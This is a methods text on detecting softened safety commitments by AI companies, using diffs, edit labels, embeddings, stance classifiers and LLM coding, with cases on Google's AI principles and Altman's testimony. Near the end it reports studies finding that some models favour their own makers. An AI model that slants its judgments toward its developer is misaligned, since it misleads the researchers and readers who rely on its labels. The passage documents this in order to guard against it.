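Jaccard similarity is the score used above to align sentences. Cosine similarity also takes account of how often each word appears. If a and b are a word's counts in the old and new texts, and Σ means adding up over all words, then:

cosine = Σ(a × b) / (√Σa² × √Σb²)

Both similarity scores range from 0 (no words in common) to 1. The table shows all three measures for OpenAI's mission statement, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

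| Return | Words before and after | Edit distance | Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 88, 64 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 2020 | 64, 60 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2021 | 60, 62 | 48 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 2022 | 62, 63 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 2024 | 63, 13 | 60 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

For 2024, the longest common subsequence has 8 words, so the edit distance is 63 + 13 − 16, or 60. The two texts share 9 of 52 distinct words, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.17.

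All three measures rank the 2022 edit as the smallest, although it is the one that added "safely". The problem is worse in long documents. If a company changes one "will" to "may" in a 10,000-word framework, the edit distance is 2. If both words also appear elsewhere in both versions, the Jaccard similarity is 1, as if nothing had changed. These measures are useful for finding heavily rewritten documents, but a low edit distance is no reason to skip a document. Calculating the measures for each sentence or section is safer.

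Cosine and Jaccard also ignore word order, so a company could move a condition from one promise to another without affecting either score.

### What changed wording revealed in company reports

Finance researchers have tested whether edits to routine documents contain information that readers miss. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with those from a year earlier. They measured similarity using edit distance, Jaccard similarity, cosine similarity and a measure based on the number of words that a diff marks as changed. They sorted the companies into five groups by similarity and followed their share prices.

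They calculated the returns from buying shares in the companies that changed their reports least and betting against those that changed them most. This would have earned 0.34% to 0.58% a month more than standard models of share returns predict, or up to about 7% a year. For changes in the risk factors section, the figure was 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year.

Share prices hardly reacted when the reports came out, but moved over the following months as investors learned the bad news in other ways. In its report for 2008, for example, the medical company Baxter warned that "additional charges" for its Colleague infusion pump were possible. A year later it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price didn't react to the new report in February 2010, but fell by more than 20% that spring, around the time newspapers reported a regulatory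 clampdown and a recall of the pump.

Cohen and colleagues think investors simply weren't comparing the texts. When more investors downloaded both years' reports together, the later price movements were smaller.

This is good evidence that small edits to dull documents can matter and that people overlook them, but it is weaker evidence about what an edit to an AI safety framework means. Cohen and colleagues could compare edits at thousands of companies with later share prices and profits, whereas only a few companies publish safety frameworks and nobody has a comparable measure of how safely they behaved afterwards.

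The direction of edits may also differ between company reports and safety frameworks. Cohen and colleagues classed 86% of the changes in company reports as negative in tone, and suggested that this is partly because shareholders mostly sue companies for hiding bad news. These reports usually become more negative because companies add warnings. In a safety framework, an added warning may show candour, and the worrying edit is often a deletion.

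The choice of measure affected which reports appeared to have changed most. Cosine similarity and the diff-based measure correlated at only 0.19, so researchers should specify their measure in advance.

### A scheme for labelling edits

After the diff lists the edits, people have to label them. The scheme below is for statements about what a company will or won't do.

| Label | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
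| Editorial | The meaning is the same | "We think" becomes "OpenAI believes" |
| Clarifying | The new text settles an ambiguity without permitting anything that the old text ruled out | "The board" becomes "the board of directors" |
| Weakening | The company may now do something that the old text ruled out | "Will test" becomes "may test" |
| Strengthening | The new text rules out something that the old text allowed | "Flagship models" becomes "all models" |
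| Removed | The statement has no counterpart in the new version or the company's other current documents | A pledge disappears |
| Moved elsewhere | The statement now appears in another section or document | A testing rule moves to a compliance policy |

Coders should look for moved text first, because otherwise they will label it as removed. A moved statement needs a second label for its wording, since companies often reword text when they move it. If one edit widens a promise's scope and weakens its verb, coders should label each change separately instead of counting the whole edit as weakened, as Zhu did.

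"Clarifying" is the label most open to abuse. A company may describe a new definition as a clarification when it excludes cases that the old wording covered. For example, a company might add a note to "We will not release dangerous models" that defines "dangerous" as able to cause at least 1,000 deaths. It could then release a model able to kill 900 people without breaking its commitment, so the edit weakens the commitment.

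As with word counts, the coders should not see the dates. The researcher can show them the two passages in each pair in random order, ask which would bind the company more tightly, and then use the dates to determine whether the later version is weaker or stronger. This won't help with the minority of edits that are famous enough for the coders to recognise.

A statement of purpose doesn't bind anyone to a specific action, so the test must be whether the company still states the aim. By that test, OpenAI's addition of "safely" in 2022 counts as a strengthening, and its deletion of the word for 2024 counts as a removal from the mission field. In a study of all the company's documents, the "removal" label would need a note that OpenAI still promises safe AGI in its Charter.

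### Google's AI Principles

In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract called Project Maven, Google published a set of AI principles that included a list of four applications it would not pursue. The list was still there on January 30, 2025, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025), but Google removed it on February 4. Maruf recovered the old version from the Wayback Machine for *Google erases promise not to use AI technology for weapons or surveillance*.

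The new version has a section on "responsible development and deployment". The Jersey Evening Post (2025) quotes its promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", and Al Jazeera's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* notes that it refers to "international law and human rights". The labels below come from comparing that text with the old list.

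| Google would not pursue | Closest text in the new version | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None that names weapons | Removed |
| Surveillance that violates international norms | General reference to international law and human rights | Removed, with some overlap |
| Technology likely to cause overall harm | General promise of oversight and due diligence | Weakening |
| Uses that contravene international law and human rights | Oversight meant to keep AI in line with them | Moved elsewhere, and weakening |

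The weapons label is the easiest to defend. Counting "safe" words would not detect the loss of the pledge, because the pledge was about weapons and injury.

The last row is the hardest to label. The phrase "international law and human rights" survives, so a keyword search would miss the change. But Google used to rule out a class of uses, and it now promises a process intended to keep its work in line with those principles. A company can follow such a process and still go ahead with a project that the old list would have ruled out. Another coder might reasonably label the third row "removed" instead of "weakened", so a study should publish the passages along with the labels.

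In its blog post about the update, Google didn't highlight the deletion and instead explained that the technology "has evolved rapidly" since 2018 (Bicheno, 2025). *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that when reporters asked, a spokesperson pointed them to the same post, in which Google argues that democracies should lead in AI development. These are reasons for changing the policy, and they don't contradict any of the labels.

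In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), EPIC, a privacy group critical of the change, describes the replacement as vague language that would allow work on military weapons and surveillance. Comparing the two versions supports that reading of what the principles now permit, but a researcher would need contracts and procurement records to find out whether Google took on such work.

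## Measuring meaning and position with embeddings and stance classifiers

Dictionaries and diffs work best when a company keeps using the same words. Embeddings can help when the wording changes, because they let a researcher compare passages by meaning. They are much worse at showing whether a passage supports or opposes a position, so researchers use stance classifiers for that.

### Passages as lists of numbers

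An embedding model turns a word or passage into a list of numbers, called a vector. Developers train the model on large amounts of text until passages with similar uses get similar numbers. In practice, a vector has hundreds or thousands of numbers, most with no meaning a person could name. The invented vectors below have only two, to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Passage | Vector |
|---|---|---|
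| A | "We test every model before release" | (4, 3) |
| B | "Outside experts examine each system before launch" | (3, 4) |
| C | "America needs more power stations" | (−3, 4) |

If each vector is drawn as an arrow from the centre of a graph, cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. The formula is the one used earlier for word counts, with the embedding's numbers in place of the counts. For A and B it gives (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (√(4² + 3²) × √(3² + 4²)), which is 24/25, or 0.96. For A and C the top line is −12 + 12, so the similarity is 0. A and B describe much the same thing, but their Jaccard similarity is 1/12, or 0.08, because the only word they share is "before".

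A researcher can also compare passages with a written description of a concept, such as "a requirement to test AI models for dangerous abilities before release". The program embeds the description and ranks every passage in the corpus by its similarity to it. This is a good way to find relevant text that a dictionary would miss.

Similarity scores are comparable only if they come from the same embedding model, because a score of 0.6 may be high for one model and ordinary for another. Scores also depend on how the description is worded. Adding "by independent experts" to the one above would favour passages about outside testing. Researchers can write three or four versions in advance and check whether the result holds for all of them.

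### The company a word keeps

Embeddings can also show whether a word's associations have changed. If a company used to discuss safety alongside testing and accidents and now discusses it alongside adversaries and national security, the word "safety" may be as common as before but refer to different work.

The traditional method is to train a separate set of word embeddings on each period's texts and compare how similar "safety" and "security" are in each. A researcher can compare these similarities directly, but measuring how far "safety" itself has moved requires aligning the two sets of vectors first, because training starts from random numbers and the axes come out differently each time. The researcher does this by rotating one set until words with stable meanings line up in both.

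This works for decades of newspapers, but a few company documents contain too little text. OpenAI's 2025 answer to the White House, for instance, has only six "safe" words. If "security" appeared within ten words of three of them, cutting one sentence that contained two of those three would lower the share near "security" from 50% to 25% (1 of 4). A model trained on so few examples will give different neighbours for "safety" when a single paragraph changes, or even when the researcher retrains it from a different random start.

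It is safer to use a model that someone has already trained on a large general collection. The researcher embeds every sentence containing "safety", averages the vectors for each year, and compares each average with written descriptions. These numbers are invented:

| Average "safety" sentence | Similarity to "testing models for accidents" | Similarity to "threats from foreign rivals" |
|---|---|---|
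| 2023 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 2025 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The 2025 sentences are 0.12 closer to foreign rivals. To see how much this depends on a few documents, the researcher can draw documents at random from each year, allowing repeats, and recalculate the shift a thousand times. If 95% of the results fall between −0.04 and 0.28, the corpus is too small to show that anything changed. With one document per year, there is nothing to resample, and the researcher should read the sentences instead.

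Ready-made models have learned how people in general use "safety" and "security", which may hide one company's unusual use of those words. Official names also distort the results, as they did for word counts, because "safety" in "US AI Safety Institute" will pull the word's average embedding towards whatever the company wrote about that institute.

Even a real shift towards "adversary" isn't necessarily softening, because a company's language would shift the same way if it started testing whether its models could help a hostile state build weapons.

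### The Harvard instrument

Carvão and colleagues, most of them at Harvard, have built the most detailed embedding-based tool for AI policy texts. It scores a text on five subjects: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each subject has a rubric of six or seven weighted items, 31 in total. In the safety rubric, testing requirements count for 25% and whistleblower protection for 10%. Carvão and colleagues interviewed 24 experts while designing the rubrics and acknowledge that the weights are partly a matter of judgment.

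They chose 91 "model policies" as typical examples of the five subjects. Most are American laws, bills and executive orders, with a few European and British texts. The tool scores each one as follows:

1. It splits the text into chunks of 200 words, each overlapping the next by 50. The 91 policies produced 1,854 chunks.
2. It embeds every chunk and the written definition of each rubric item.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity between every chunk and every item.
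4. For each item, it keeps the score of the best-matching chunk in the document.
5. It multiplies the item scores by their weights and adds them up, giving a score out of 100 for each subject.

Scoring a document by its highest-scoring chunk keeps a short provision from being missed in a long document. If one chunk of a bill scores 0.70 on whistleblower protection and nine others score 0.30, the bill scores 0.70 rather than the average of 0.34. Carvão and colleagues warn that a single stray passage can inflate a document's score in the same way, and they did not test other ways of combining the chunk scores.

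Differences in document length can also distort a study of softening, because a longer document has more chunks and therefore more chances of a high score. OpenAI's 2023 answer, at about 2,300 words, would give 15 chunks, and its 2025 answer, at about 5,000 words, would give 33. The later answer could score higher on safety just because it is longer. Averaging the best three chunks would help a little, but comparing sections of similar length would be better.

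### How well the scores separate subjects

The tool scored 73 of the 91 model policies highest on the subject Carvão and colleagues had assigned them. Most of the other 18 were safety policies. On average, the 20 safety policies scored slightly higher on national security (54.7) than on safety (53.3). Carvão and colleagues see such overlap as a real feature of the policies, since both rubrics cover cybersecurity. They may be right, but measuring whether a company has moved from safety to national security requires a tool that can distinguish the two.

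Most similarity scores fall between 40 and 65, partly because embedding models tend to produce scores in a narrow range, and this makes middling scores hard to interpret. The AI provisions of the US annual defence bill score 49.29 on antitrust, almost as high as the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, at 50.31. Applying the paper's weights to its published item scores gives the Sherman Act, the founding American antitrust law, only about 41. The Sherman Act dates from 1890 and the rubric describes competition in AI markets, so the defence bill probably scores higher just because it discusses AI. A score near 50 may therefore be very weak evidence that a document deals with the subject at all.

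Three different national security documents also have identical published scores on all six items, to two decimal places, which suggests that the same text was scored more than once. The paper's discussion gives one executive order a score of 41.13 for energy, but the table of scores lists 67.35. Neither problem undermines the method, but anyone reusing the data should check it first.

Carvão and colleagues tried the tool on 883 further documents from AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI governance texts. They checked some of the results by hand against AGORA's tags. They also sorted all 883 documents by highest-scoring subject and compared the totals with those from two commercial language models. The totals were broadly similar for antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, but the methods divided documents differently between safety and national security. Similar totals are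 fairly weak evidence, because two methods can each find 100 documents about industrial policy without choosing the same 100. None of the 883 documents are by private companies, so a researcher would have to validate the tool again before using it on a company's blog post or safety framework.

### The comparison with commercial models

Carvão and colleagues also gave the rubrics to six commercial language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5. All six received the same prompt, written to resemble one a policy analyst might type, and scored each item from 0 to 100.

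They concluded that the commercial models obscure differences that the instrument shows. For the Digital Markets Act, the instrument's scores range from 39.24 on industrial policy to 50.31 on antitrust. Gemini and Grok gave the law 100 on antitrust, and 2.5 and 0 respectively on industrial policy. DeepSeek gave the defence bill 38.75 on national security and 0 on both antitrust and civil rights. Scores from GPT-5.2, Claude and Kimi were more widely spread.

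The pattern is real, but it is unclear whether the instrument is more accurate than the commercial models. The commercial models were instructed to give 0 when a text did not address an item, so a 0 for antitrust in a defence bill may be a correct answer. Cosine similarities between policy texts are rarely close to 0, whatever the texts contain. The prompt also allowed at most 35,000 characters of each bill, so the models may have scored only part of a long law that the instrument processed in full. Carvão and colleagues say that the difference does not make their tool superior. Hand-coded scores for the same texts would help show which is more accurate.

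### Why topic is not position

Carvão and colleagues state that their scores measure whether a topic is present, and do not distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts it or creates an exemption. This is the most important limitation for detecting softened safety language.

"Congress should require a licence for the most powerful AI models" and "Congress should never require a licence for the most powerful AI models" would both score as highly similar to a description of AI licensing, because both are about that topic. If a company moved from the first sentence to the second, its score might not change. A company that wrote three pages against licensing would probably score higher than one that supported it in a sentence.

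To find out what a company is asking for, a researcher has to measure its stance, which has two parts. The target is what the company takes a position on, and the label is the position, usually "for", "against" or "none". "Regulation" is too vague a target to label, because a company can support federal testing rules and oppose state liability laws. A usable target would be "a legal requirement to obtain government permission before releasing the most capable AI models".

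Stance is different from sentiment, which is the emotional tone of a text. These invented sentences show how the two can come apart:

| Sentence | Tone | Position on licensing |
|---|---|---|
| "Licensing would be a wonderful step forward." | Positive | For |
| "Without licensing, the consequences could be catastrophic." | Negative | For |
| "Our industry is thriving because it needs no licence." | Positive | Against |
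| "Licensing would cripple American companies." | Negative | Against |

A sentiment tool would get the two middle rows wrong. That mistake would be common with companies' safety statements, because people usually argue for a safety rule by describing what could go wrong without it.

### One speaker, two targets

A speaker can also express different attitudes to two targets in the same statement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They obtained 1,943 conclusions, assigned each to between one and three topics, and labelled the attitude to each topic as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic.

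In one episode, the AI researcher Sergey Levine concluded that today's risks come more from human misuse and from systems that aren't safe and reliable enough than from systems that are too capable. Koçak and colleagues coded this as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about the safety and reliability of AI systems. A single label for the whole statement would leave out one of these two positions.

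Of the 1,047 conclusions with more than one topic, 174 (17%) expressed different attitudes to different topics, as Levine's answer did. A study that gives each passage one overall label would misdescribe those 174.

The podcast study also shows that opposite labels do not always mean disagreement. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and asked whether one person could hold both. They found that 82% of the pairs on existential risk were incompatible, compared with only 26% of those on AI and human relationships. For example, someone can believe that chatbots comfort lonely people and also that they can be used to manipulate children. The same test is useful for a company's statements from two different years, which do not show a change of position if one person could sincerely make both at the same time.

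### Training a stance classifier

A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled:

1. Define the target and the labels in writing.
2. Have two people label a sample independently, say 600 sentences, and settle their disagreements.
3. Set aside 200 sentences for testing. Sentences from one document should all go into the same group, or the classifier will be tested on text very like what it has already seen.
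4. Train the program on the other 400. It adjusts a set of numerical weights until its labels match the human ones as closely as possible.
5. Run it on the 200 test sentences, and calculate precision and recall for each label and each year.
6. Run it on the rest of the corpus.

In the simplest version of step 4, each word has a weight. Suppose that "require" has a weight of 1.2, "licensing" 0.3, "not" −0.4 and every other word 0. The classifier adds up the weights and converts the total, s, to a probability of "for" with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). "Congress should require licensing" totals 1.5, which gives 82%. "Congress should not require licensing" totals 1.1, which gives 75%, so the classifier would label both sentences "for". A classifier built on a language model accounts for word order and handles the second sentence much better, though it can still fail on less direct wording, such as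 "we would caution against".

Most sentences in a company document take no position on any given target. If 190 of the 200 test sentences have the label "none", a program that labels every sentence "none" is 95% accurate but misses all 10 sentences that take a position. This is why step 5 includes precision and recall for each label. The researcher may also need to add sentences that are likely to take a position to the training set, which can be found by embedding a description of the target and searching for similar sentences.

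The classifier may also learn to recognise the year rather than the stance. If nearly all the "for" examples come from 2023 and nearly all the "against" examples from 2025, it will associate the word "accountability" with support for licensing because the government's 2023 request used it. It would then find a change of stance between almost any 2023 document and any 2025 document. The training set should include both positions from both years, even if some examples have to come from trade associations or campaign groups.

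### Using entailment instead

Entailment-based classifiers need no training examples for a new subject because they use a model already trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

1. Turn each label into a sentence, such as "The author supports requiring a licence to release powerful AI models" and "The author opposes requiring a licence to release powerful AI models".
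2. Pair each passage from the corpus with each of these sentences.
3. Ask the model how likely it is that the sentence follows from the passage.
4. Choose the label with the higher probability, or "none" if neither passes a set level, say 70%.
5. Check a hand-labelled sample, as with any other classifier.

The last step is easy to skip, because the method seems to work straight away. But the results can depend heavily on how the researcher phrases the sentences in step 1. A passage saying that Congress "might consider" licensing may not pass the level for "supports requiring", but could easily pass it for "is open to". Neither answer is wrong, so the study has to decide beforehand how much support is enough. (Researchers increasingly prompt a general-purpose language model instead, which is a subject of its own.)

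Whichever classifier they use, researchers should keep the label "none" separate from "against". A company that has stopped asking for licensing has changed what it says, but that is a weaker finding than if it had started opposing licensing.

### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

Sam Altman's two appearances before the US Senate show how much a stance classifier's result depends on the target. Critics often cite the appearances as evidence of a reversal, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described the later hearing as a notable shift in posture for industry leaders such as Altman.

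The earlier hearing took place on May 16, 2023, according to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, a rush transcript that advises readers to confirm quotations against the video. That is sensible advice, because Altman worded the licensing proposal in at least three ways:

- In the written version, Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, said that the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities.
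- In the spoken version that The Washington Times (2023) quoted, the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements".
- Altman also proposed an agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023).

The written version allows for registration alone, which is a much lighter duty than a licence. The spoken version drops registration, adds testing and weakens "should" to "might". The agency proposal is by far the strongest, so a study that used it as the baseline would find a bigger change by 2025 than one that used "might consider".

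OpenAI's website lists the written testimony as submitted on June 22, 2023. But the text mentions a White House meeting "earlier this month" and cites web pages accessed in mid-May, so it was clearly written for the May hearing. The hearing date is the better one to file it under.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) is the official record of the later hearing, on May 8, 2025. In his prepared statement, Altman never mentions licensing. He says that AGI must be safe to reach its full potential and that OpenAI tests its models "relentlessly", but he asks for no safety rules. Most of the statement is about progress, infrastructure and American leadership. In his opening remarks, Altman departed from the statement to tell a story about growing up with computers. He added, "I do not want to live in Europe either," as Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, had just criticised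 European regulation.

Cruz opened the hearing by praising the "light touch" Congress took with the internet in the 1990s. When Altman was later asked how to keep investment in America, he said, "Of course, there need to be some guardrails", and then called for "an approach like the internet". After Cruz's opening, that phrase was a fairly clear request for light regulation, but a classifier given only the phrase would probably find no position on regulation. Classifying single sentences removes this context, so with testimony it is worth including the question and the relevant opening statement.

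PC Gamer quotes Altman saying it would be hard to comply with "50 different sets of regulations" and that "one federal framework that is light touch" seemed fine. The target of his objection is the variety of state laws. Someone could share that objection and still want the federal framework to include licences.

Pre-approval is also a separate target. According to news reports, Cruz asked about a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval, and Altman answered that it would be disastrous. A coder should copy the full exchange from the official record before labelling it, because the label depends on the question as much as the answer. Rejecting a system Cruz had already called heavy-handed is not quite the same as rejecting a licence for a few very capable models.

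The table sets out the labels by target.

| Target | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Some government rules for AI | For: "regulation of AI is essential" | For: "some guardrails" |
| Licensing or registration of the most capable models | For, with wording of varying strength | None in the prepared statement or opening remarks |
| European-style prior approval | None in the written testimony | Against, according to news reports |
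| One federal framework instead of 50 state ones | None in the written testimony | For |

A study of the broadest target, "support for AI regulation", would label Altman as in favour both times and miss what critics are complaining about. On licensing, Altman went from proposing it to leaving it out of his prepared statement. If his "disastrous" answer were coded as opposition to any kind of prior approval, the study would record a reversal rather than an omission.

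The test from the podcast study gives a more cautious result. One person could support licences above a high threshold and still reject a European-style system, so the statements don't strictly contradict each other. But few people who still wanted a licensing agency would have failed to say so in response to that question. OpenAI's submission to the White House eight weeks earlier, which proposed cooperation on a "purely voluntary" basis, also suggests that the company no longer wanted one. There is strong evidence that OpenAI had stopped asking for licensing, and good but less direct evidence that it had come to oppose its own 2023 proposal.

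The choice of hearing explains some of the difference in emphasis, since the later one was all about winning a geopolitical race (Fortune, 2025). It explains less about the answer on prior approval, because Altman could have used that question to defend licensing.

### Placing documents on a scale

Stance classifiers sort passages into categories. Text scaling instead gives each document a position on a line, using nothing but word counts. The best-known method is Wordfish, which Slapin and Proksch introduced in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time-Series Party Positions from Texts* (2008) and applied to German party manifestos. It assumes that a document's position affects how often each word appears in it:

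expected count of word j in document i = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼ × ωᵢ)

Here α accounts for the document's length and ψ for how common the word is overall. ω is the document's position, which the researcher wants to know, and β is how strongly the word separates documents at one end of the line from those at the other.

Suppose two documents of equal length have positions of +1 and −1, "burdensome" has a β of 0.7, and α and ψ add up to 1 for both. The expected count of "burdensome" is e^1.7, or about 5.5, in the first document and e^0.3, or about 1.3, in the second. A word like "the" has a β close to 0, so its expected count is nearly the same in both. The program starts with rough guesses for the positions and word weights, then adjusts them in turn until the expected counts fit the real ones as well as possible.

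Wordfish's main appeal is that it needs no labeled texts, but this also means the researcher doesn't choose what its scale measures. The method finds whatever difference between texts best explains their word counts, and the researcher has to work out afterwards what that difference is.

The political scientist Heike Klüver applied the method to lobbying in *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis* (2009). Klüver analysed submissions to a European Commission consultation on carbon dioxide emissions from cars, and found that the computer's estimates broadly agreed with hand coding. The estimates can be used to measure influence if the interest groups, the draft policy and the final policy are all placed on the same scale, because a researcher can then see which groups the policy moved towards.

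In *Quantitative Text Analysis and the Study of EU Lobbying and Interest Groups* (2015), Bunea and Ibenskas objected mainly that lobbying submissions do not suit the method's assumptions. Party manifestos are long and cover much of the same ground, whereas interest groups often send short responses about the parts of a proposal that affect them. Their words may therefore differ because they are discussing different things. Klüver replied the same year, in *The Promises of Quantitative Text Analysis in Interest Group Research*, that the method is still valuable if researchers choose suitable texts and validate the results. Hand coding, the obvious alternative, is slow and expensive for large collections.

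Both sides accept that the estimates need checking, and for AI companies Bunea and Ibenskas's worry looks well founded. If a researcher ran Wordfish on companies' answers to the 2023 and 2025 requests together, the biggest difference in vocabulary would be between "accountability" and "export controls", so the line would mostly show which request each document answered. Using only the 2025 responses would remove that problem, but the line might then run from copyright to data centres, which would place publishers and chip companies far apart even if they hadn't disagreed about anything.

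A researcher can check whether Wordfish's scale measures subjects or positions by reading the thirty or so words with the largest positive and negative β. If the words name subjects, the scale measures subjects. If they include words such as "mandatory" and "voluntary", it may measure something closer to a position on regulation. The researcher should then hand-code about thirty submissions for their stance on the chosen target and see whether Wordfish puts them in a similar order.

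Another option is to scale only the passages about the target. This makes the subject more uniform but leaves very little text. OpenAI's section on regulation in its 2025 answer is about 400 words long, so a single repeated phrase could determine the company's estimated position. Some error may be tolerable with hundreds of respondents, but for five or six AI companies, labelling every recommendation by hand would take a few days and be much easier to defend.

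## Coding submissions and testimony with large language models

Labelling every recommendation by hand is practical for five or six companies, but not for a docket of 10,068 responses. A large language model can label them all without training examples. The researcher puts the codebook and a passage into a prompt, and the model returns a label. The method is fast enough that IFP published its analysis of the AI Action Plan responses five days after the government released them. The researcher spends most of the time writing precise instructions and checking whether the model followed them.

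### Writing the codebook

A model learns everyday meanings of words like "protest" and "safety" from its training text, and may apply them instead of the researcher's definitions. Halterman and Keith (2024) point out in *Codebook LLMs* that one dataset of protests includes rallies in support of a person or cause, while another excludes them. A model that relies on the everyday meaning will mislabel such rallies for at least one dataset. When they gave small open models three published codebooks, one model labelled a sentence about education funding as pro-welfare, although the entry for that category included the line "This category excludes education."

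Those models are old now, but the tests are easy to repeat on newer ones. For example, the researcher can replace each label with a meaningless name such as "LABEL_1". If accuracy drops, the model was relying on the label's name and not just its definition.

Halterman and Keith recommend giving each category a label, a one-sentence definition, notes on what to include and exclude, and examples. The entry below follows that pattern, with the examples in a separate table.

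| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | Supports mandatory pre-deployment testing |
| Definition | The author wants the law to require developers to test AI models for dangerous abilities before release |
| Include | Duties that cover only some models or apply only under stated conditions. Record the condition. If the passage doesn't say when testing must happen, record "timing not stated" |
| Exclude | Voluntary testing, and descriptions of the company's own tests |
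| Opposes | The author rejects such a duty, or asks for voluntary testing in its place |
| Unclear | The passage discusses a legal duty to test, but the author's position is ambiguous |
| Not addressed | The passage is about another subject, or mentions testing without discussing whether the law should require it |
| Evidence | Copy the exact words that justify the label |

The next table applies it to three statements from the 2025 responses. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) quotes the statements from Anthropic and ServiceNow, a business software company, and NBC Chicago quotes the one from OpenAI.

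| Statement | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: if there is evidence of critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks" | Supports | Asks for a duty. Condition: evidence of critical risks. Timing not stated |
| OpenAI: a "voluntary partnership between the federal government and the private sector" | Not addressed | Doesn't mention testing |
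| ServiceNow: "voluntary—rather than compulsory—standards" that include testing | Opposes | Asks for voluntary testing in place of a duty |

Anthropic doesn't say in its sentence that the tests must come before release, so a stricter coder might choose "unclear". Recording the timing separately lets the researcher count the sentence either way. The label for OpenAI's phrase has to be based on the passage itself, although a coder who knows that OpenAI asked for "purely voluntary" cooperation elsewhere may want to choose "opposes".

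The "not addressed" label needs as much care as the others. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) examined two published codebooks and traced many of the model's errors to the leftover category. One codebook, for politicians' statements about European summits, had a "descriptive" category for statements that give nobody credit or blame. According to a note, this category included statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do, but another rule allowed credit for future actions. Of the 70 statements the model labelled descriptive, human coders had put 29 in other categories. A similar conflict would seriously distort a study of consultation responses, where nearly every recommendation contains "should".

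Human coders often resolve such conflicts by talking to each other. According to Tai and Li, the team that wrote the summit codebook reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. Like the independent coders, a language model has only the text. Tai and Li also wrote one revision of the text that improved the results of Google's Gemma model on the category it targeted but worsened those of Meta's Llama model, so a researcher who changes models should test the codebook again.

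### Running the model

With the codebook written, the procedure has six steps:

1. Split each document into passages, ideally one recommendation each, and include the heading and neighbouring sentences as context.
2. Replace the company's name, its products and the date with neutral markers where possible.
3. Send each passage in a fresh session with the full codebook, and ask for a label and an exact supporting quotation.
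4. Use a program to search for each quotation in the passage, and read any case where it isn't there.
5. Use one fixed version of the model, with the same settings and prompt, for the whole corpus.
6. Store every output, including failed and repeated runs.

Hiding names matters because models, like people, use them as clues. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave four models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos and varied the party named in each. Compared with naming no party, naming the Greens made a "positive" label about 14 percentage points more likely, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label about 17 points more likely. Human coders in the original experiment had reacted only to those two parties, but the models also reacted to the centre-left and centre-right ones. The models date from 2024, but a newer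 one could plausibly treat an ambiguous sentence as pro-safety because Anthropic wrote it, or as weaker because it is dated 2025 and the model has learned that critics say companies softened their safety language.

The model used for coding may come from one of the companies in the study. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models to discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable towards their own makers, but the study found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. *Value Leakage* (2026), which used different questions, also found that Claude models favoured Anthropic, but that GPT models were neutral and Gemini models were biased against Google. Neither study tested the labelling of policy documents, so the effect there is unknown. A simple precaution is to code the corpus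 with models from two makers and check whether either model rates its own maker's documents more favourably than the other model does.

Hiding names can make a model's results less accurate. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, used a model to predict cuts in companies' credit ratings from transcripts of calls with investors. Its predictions were worse on anonymised transcripts, partly because it interpreted the same passages differently without the names and numbers. In a policy text, "we will report the results to [AGENCY]" could refer to a regulator or an advisory body. It is better to hide only the author's identity and the date, and to keep the names of agencies and laws.

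The model may still recognise the author after names are masked. OpenAI's phrase "freedom of intelligence", for example, would identify the company. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) describes testing this directly by asking a model to guess the company from the masked text. If it often guesses correctly, the researcher can code a sample with and without names and report how many labels change.

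Requiring a quotation for each label makes the label easy to check, because a reader can search the submission for the quoted words. Human authors would benefit from the same check. Carvão and colleagues attribute the phrase "voluntary—rather than compulsory—standards" to both ServiceNow and Johnson & Johnson. The two companies may have used the same words, or one quotation may be misattributed. Searching both submissions would show which.

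Fixing the model version and keeping the outputs matter because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran each model ten times on its least random setting. The Llama models were almost perfectly consistent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's runs agreed at an average alpha of only 0.78. A company can also withdraw a model, so a researcher who may need to repeat the coding years later has a reason to choose one with downloadable weights.

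### The Harvard coding

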